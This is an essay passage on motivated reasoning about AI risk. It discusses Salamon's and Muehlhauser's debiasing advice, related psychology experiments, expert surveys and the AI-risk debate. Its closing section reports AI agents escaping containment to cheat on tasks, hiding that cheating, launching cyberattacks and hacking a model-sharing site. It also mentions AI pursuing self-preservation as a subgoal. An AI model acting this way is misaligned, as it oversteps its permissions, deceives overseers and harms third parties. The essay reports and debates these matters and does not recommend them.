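Salamon first asks herself what would be bad about taking in the information. She sometimes imagines a button that will make her take it in, counts down to pressing it, and waits for an objection. She then lists the decisions the new belief does not settle and promises herself time to make each one properly. If she still feels averse, she looks for another hidden link. Once, when she was trying to save money, she noticed that she was hurrying to buy a pizza before she could think about the cost. She promised herself she could have it if she still wanted it after thinking, and her resistance vanished.

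One of her own examples is the fear that AI timelines might be short (that very capable AI might be only a few years away) because "I'd have to rethink all my plans". For example, a 30-year-old teacher who is about to start a six-year part-time degree might avoid articles predicting superintelligence within five years. When she asks herself why, her answer is that if she believed them, she would have to leave her job and work on AI safety. Here P is the prediction and Q is the career change. Whether Q follows depends on whether anyone can still change the outcome, whether she has skills that would help, and how much she owes to strangers. She can promise herself that believing the prediction will not settle any of these questions. She may then manage to read the articles, give the prediction a 30% chance of being right, and decide to postpone the degree but keep teaching.

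The promise is easy to keep when the duty doesn't follow from the prediction. But if she has rare skills that people working on the problem badly need, and she already believes she should prevent great harm when she can, then at least part of the duty does follow. If she tells herself she can decide later and never does, she is avoiding the decision instead of the belief. Yudkowsky did something like this in 2001, when he revised his belief but kept his strategy.

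Salamon's wording allows for this, since she says she may keep her old plans "if that's actually better". She also argues for being lenient with oneself, because if her mind expects her to override what she wants whenever the truth is inconvenient, it will learn to hide the truth from her. She therefore tries to follow rules that let information flow freely, even if they don't always pick the best action. For the worried reader, this means first judging how close superintelligence is, while promising not to give up everything else because of the answer. Even if some duty follows, it may be much smaller than a duty to give "all possible resources". As a child, Salamon was afraid to consider giving any of her allowance to the poor, in case she had to give all of it.

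### What the experiments found

Salamon calls her account of causes mostly guesswork, and most of her examples are lightly fictionalised. The best evidence that people reject a claim because of what it seems to require of them comes from *Solution Aversion*, by the psychologists Campbell and Kay (2014). They proposed that many people who doubt that a problem exists are objecting to the usual solution.

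In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century, and then evaluated a policy to address this. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of the Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another regulation, and 55% did when the policy relied on the free market. The Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy. In another experiment, about violent break-ins, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

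The policy doesn't affect how much the planet will warm, so this looks a lot like the case of the girl and her spelling. Republicans accepted the warming (P) more readily when it no longer seemed to lead to regulation (Q). But Campbell and Kay replaced the unwelcome solution themselves rather than teaching anyone to separate a belief from a decision, so their results support Salamon's diagnosis more than her cure.

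The gap of 33 percentage points is also uncertain. Duke Today reports that the samples had between 120 and 188 people. If 120 people were split evenly by party and by policy, each percentage would come from only 30 Republicans, and the margin of error on the gap would be about 23 points either way.

Studies with far more participants have found much smaller effects from climate messages. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first tried to replicate the effects of three well-known strategies with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that they persuaded anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none made people donate more. In *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political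 Divides*, Reinhart and Pobis (2026) report that a message about the scientific consensus did the most to convince people of past warming, but moved beliefs by only a few points.

Campbell and Kay co-wrote the 2026 paper. It covers persuasion in general rather than simply repeating their 2014 experiment, but the messages worked about equally well on both parties. If a congenial policy could move Republicans by 33 points and Democrats by none, targeted messages would probably show a bigger difference. Solution aversion may well exist, but it is probably much weaker than the 2014 figures suggest.

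*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the classic study on weighing the evidence, the step after the retreat. It covers two experiments with a total of 150 participants, one on how people judge new evidence about the death penalty and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In the death penalty experiment, the instruction was to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

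In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This supports the point of Muehlhauser's joke about chanting "Do not commit confirmation bias", since most people already think they are being fair and need something specific to do. Someone who dismisses a forecast of superintelligence in five years because forecasters are often wrong could ask whether they would dismiss a forecast of fifty years for the same reason.

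The results have partly held up, though mostly in studies of other biases. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) found in two studies that considering the opposite reduced anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. A 2024 experiment on choosing suppliers, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, had more mixed results. Participants who had seen a high number put the chance of using the supplier again at 68% if they considered the opposite and 74% if they did not. That difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for a change only in the predicted direction. Their ratings of the supplier's service hardly differed. Anchoring can also occur without an unwelcome idea, so these experiments provide little evidence about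 flinching.

It is also unclear why the method works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, gives two possible explanations. People who think of an opposing possibility may settle on a view between the two, or they may feel less certain and so choose a middling answer. Either would make a biased person more moderate, which helps when the truth lies in the middle but would not have helped Onoda much, because the war was over.

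Neither the line of retreat nor naming the flinch seems to have been tested directly. The nearest thing to a test of naming is awareness training, in which experimenters explain a bias to people who may have it. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes an experiment in which participants read about a research study, learned that it was invented, and then got help letting go of the opinion they had formed from it. Some had awareness training, while others wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view or read three that the experimenters supplied. Awareness training helped. Many people keep such opinions after a retraction, as 364 of 876 participants did in a 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing misinformation correction*. In these experiments, someone else pointed out the bias just after participants learned that the study was invented,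 whereas Muehlhauser's readers have to notice it themselves while they are still tempted to avoid the thought.

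## Does the advice favour alarming conclusions about AI?

Muehlhauser gives his warning just before the chapters on what superintelligence could do to the world, so readers could easily take it as a hint about what to conclude. He never sets out an argument for leaning towards alarm, but the chapter implies one:

1. The implications of superintelligence are unwelcome.
2. People underrate unwelcome ideas.
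3. So people who rely on their unaided judgement will underrate these implications, and should correct for this.

Muehlhauser notes in Facing the Intelligence Explosion that he still rejects some beliefs that scare him, so he isn't treating fear as proof that a belief is true. But he doesn't say whether his beliefs about AI scare or attract him. All his examples of flinching involve people who prefer a comfortable belief, and none involves someone who believed something frightening too easily.

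People also overrate unwelcome ideas. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who thinks fears of superintelligence are misguided, gives an example in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). In his twenties he often drove home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies and fringe theories. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. People tend to underrate unwelcome ideas, but not always, and the experiments that show this tendency are mostly about politics and medical tests, not predictions of disaster.

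Cegłowski also describes people who faced a frightening idea and rejected it. In 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, someone at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was reasonable because nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. They could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a superintelligence would behave.

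### The appeal of an alarming future

Some people find the implications of superintelligence appealing. In his memoir chapter, Muehlhauser admits that he is drawn to "epic" things, such as the rock band Muse and the film *Avatar*. He ends the book with "Engineering Utopia", where he invites readers to imagine a life without pain. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, one reader said that Muehlhauser had obviously written this ending for its emotional appeal. Another asked him to add a disclaimer that the real outcome would probably be completely different, and he did. The book therefore offers readers a terrible danger, a wonderful reward and a chance to help decide which one happens.

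Cegłowski thinks this combination works like a religion. He counts four ways superintelligence is supposed to make people immortal: it could keep their bodies young, copy their brains into computers, rebuild the dead from other people's memories, or restore them from a backup if the world is already a simulation. He also worries about telling a twenty-year-old programmer that the happiness of trillions of future beings depends on his work. Believing this may frighten the programmer, but it also makes his job seem very important.

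One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on weak points asked him to try its method on his own beliefs about rationality and the singularity. The reader suspected that he credited technology with the babies modern medicine saves but ignored nuclear waste and ruined oceans, much as the believers in his essay thank God only for births. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had argued the opposite. He holds scientists partly responsible for the dangers they create, and his institute exists because he fears what one technology could do. The first reader had guessed the wrong weak point, but the request was fair, because someone who has spent his career trying to prevent a catastrophe might find it painful to learn that none was coming.

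The best reply is that both of Muehlhauser's techniques can also be used to question alarming conclusions. As director of the institute, he could have left himself a line of retreat by imagining that superintelligence was centuries away and that he had to close the institute, find other work and explain himself to his donors. If he had caught himself dismissing a good argument for long timelines, he could have named that flinch too.

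But this means nobody can tell which way a reader leans just from knowing that the subject is frightening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Before the event, the median answer was already between 40% and 60%. The median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The audience chose to attend, so it doesn't represent the public, but few of its members probably needed urging to take the danger seriously.

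### Anyone can make the accusation

On the discussion page, a creationist with a degree in biochemistry wrote that believers in evolution behave exactly as the creationists in Muehlhauser's example do, and that endogenous retroviruses are far from decisive evidence of common ancestry. Readers voted his comment down, and at first nobody answered it. He took this as proof that they would rather scoff than confront their own self-deception, and pointed out that confronting it was the purpose of the chapter.

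One reader eventually told him that the site considered the matter settled. Another argued that evolution explains the huge complexity of living things from a simple starting point, while a designer is one more complex thing to explain. Only the second reply helps a reader decide who is right, because each side could keep accusing the other of flinching.

Muehlhauser could likewise dismiss speculation about his own motives as "psychologizing", since it doesn't address the evidence. But he admits that motives are still somewhat relevant.

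Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher with nothing to gain would warn of a danger 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by eight. Suppose a colleague whose job depends on the danger would warn of it 80% of the time either way. His warning gives listeners no reason to change their estimate of the odds, but his motive doesn't make the danger any less likely. If he also publishes an experiment that others can repeat, they can judge the experiment without trusting him.

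Both kinds of argument appeared after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One blogger who defended the book thought many of its critics were really worried about their credibility or respectability. This may be true of some of them, but it doesn't rebut their criticisms.

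The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, called the book deeply flawed. He agreed that nobody knows how to make AI behave reliably as people want, and that governments should worry more. But he denied that a superintelligence would inevitably try to eliminate humanity, and said the book's scenario requires a long string of unlikely events. The blogger answered that an AI could do this without malice if its goals left no room for people, and that it could try another plan whenever one failed. Readers can judge these arguments without knowing what either man wanted to believe. Marcus also accepted so many of the book's unwelcome claims that flinching seems unlikely to explain his objections to the others.

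### How large should the correction be?

Someone who decides that she has been flinching still doesn't know how far to change her estimate. Suppose she puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The median estimate from 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) was also 10%, although the models were trained on human writing and may reflect its biases.

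A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If she thinks fear has made her underrate the risk and doubles the odds, they become 2 to 9, or about 18%. If she thinks excitement has made her overrate it and halves them, they become 1 to 18, or about 5%. Her estimate could therefore differ by a factor of more than three depending on which bias she thinks she has, without any new evidence.

In Muehlhauser's defence, he never tells readers to raise their estimates of AI risk. He asks them to make an idea less scary so that they can assess the evidence more fairly, and how far they should change their minds then depends on that evidence. A reader who has seen only rebuttals of AI risk could read the best argument that the risk is real and find it stronger or weaker than she expected.

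This is a good answer, but it conflicts with the chapter's implied argument. If a reader is confident that a fair look will raise her estimate, she should raise it now, for the same reason that Yudkowsky expects an honest inquirer to be as ready to lower an estimate as to raise it. The advice is neutral for a reader who doesn't know which way she has been biased, but a reader who accepts that people underrate the dangers of AI thinks she does know, and she will probably start reading with a higher estimate.

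### Arguments that nobody in the room can refute

Muehlhauser could easily mistake a sensible habit for flinching. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay, Scott Alexander defends people who refuse to believe an argument even though they can't find a flaw in it.

When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it so convincing that he saw little need to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and felt stupid. The replies to those rebuttals convinced him too, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and each seemed to have practically proved it. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that in ancient history a false argument convinces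 him as easily as a true one. Finding such an argument convincing therefore leaves the odds unchanged for him, just as the biased colleague's warning does. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

Cegłowski applies this to superintelligence. He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to his door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their arguments seem irrefutable. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and he judges from all his experience that they belong to a cult. He finds many believers in superintelligence "freakishly smart" and able to out-argue almost anyone, so losing an argument to them is weak evidence that they are right.

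Alexander's view is a serious problem for Muehlhauser, who spent only a week looking for counterarguments before accepting the intelligence explosion as likely. It resembles Salamon's point about people who avoid a question for fear of reaching an inaccurate answer, but Alexander goes further because he is willing to hear a convincing argument and then ignore it.

However, Alexander doesn't recommend this for everything. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and defers to experts on those where he knows little and clever nonsense is common. Deferring works for Velikovsky because historians reject him almost unanimously, but experts on AI are less united. Someone who adopted the 2023 median would still believe there was a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures. Alexander also concedes that people who never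 learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but are the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

Besides his point about the funny robes, Cegłowski gives a dozen or so objections to the idea itself, which are more useful because people can check them. One of them supports the alarmed side. He points out that programmers can't even make a secure webcam, so they have little hope of giving a self-improving machine a permanent set of morals. This casts doubt on whether a superintelligence would be safe, but not on whether anyone will build one.

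### Who has flinched?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says that he avoided facing an uncomfortable conclusion about AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of AI. He understood the argument but had not digested what it meant for his own career, and he still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, it had impressed him so much that he began to revise his forecast of human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

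He was blunter three years later in an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), where he wrote that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing work he loved.

Bengio's own account is better evidence than an outsider's guess about his motives, and it fits Muehlhauser's description closely. But Bengio also had ordinary reasons for his old opinion. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it seemed plausible that any danger was far off, and he changed his mind when much better ones appeared. He cannot easily tell how much of his earlier calm came from those reasons and how much from his wishes. By 2026 he also had something to gain from the alarming view, because he had founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds safer AI, and was asking his readers to join efforts like it. In 2023 he had asked people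 on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

Staff at AI companies have strong reasons to play down the danger, but some do the opposite. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, key people who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Coxon said that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. If he is right, those colleagues have not flinched from the belief, though some may be avoiding the question of what to do about it.

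Alarm about the future can also distract people from unwelcome facts about the present. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports the journalist Alex Reisner's complaint that Bengio had warned of future deceptive AI without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar criticism of AI researchers in general. Neither criticism makes the future danger less likely.

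Ignorance could explain some of the disagreement without any flinching. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

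Field suggests that sceptics may not know the research. But worried people are more likely to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship on AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field also gave each participant a short, randomly chosen passage to read. Three of the four passages were warnings, and none clearly changed people's opinions. Perhaps five minutes of reading is too little, or perhaps ignorance isn't the main problem. Some experts may even not know the research because they have avoided the subject, and the survey can't identify them.

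In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. On existential risk, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop defences, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could cause extinction.

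So both sides have real reasons, and evidence could change them. But Koçak and colleagues studied only what people said, which may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. Wishes could also most easily influence forecasts and causal claims about machines that don't exist yet, because there are so few facts to check them against.

### What has happened since

Some of those facts are now known. Cegłowski argued in 2016 that AI was succeeding because engineers trained fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that the only way to improve such systems was to retrain them on even more. He was largely right about the method. Bengio thought that GPT-4's progress came mainly from more computing power, longer training and more or better data. But the method has gone much further than Cegłowski expected.

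Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) says that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes AI capabilities as accelerating. This supports Muehlhauser's claim that AI would keep advancing as science did, although a superintelligence would have to do far more than the AI described in the report.

AI systems have also begun to misbehave in ways that people had only predicted. In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share AI models. Earlier that year, Bengio had told Transformer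 that several concerns were only theoretical until recently and that people couldn't be "in total denial" about the risks.

These concerns have become harder to dismiss as fantasy without flinching. But Muehlhauser's most alarming claims remain in dispute. Benton reports that the leading companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself, and warns that progress could become uncontrollable if they succeed. Nobody has yet shown, though, that such AI would produce the sudden explosion Good imagined. People also survived the incidents of 2026 and could investigate them afterwards. LeCun can cite this as evidence that people will catch and fix failures, while Yampolskiy can answer that they may get no second chance with a much more capable system.
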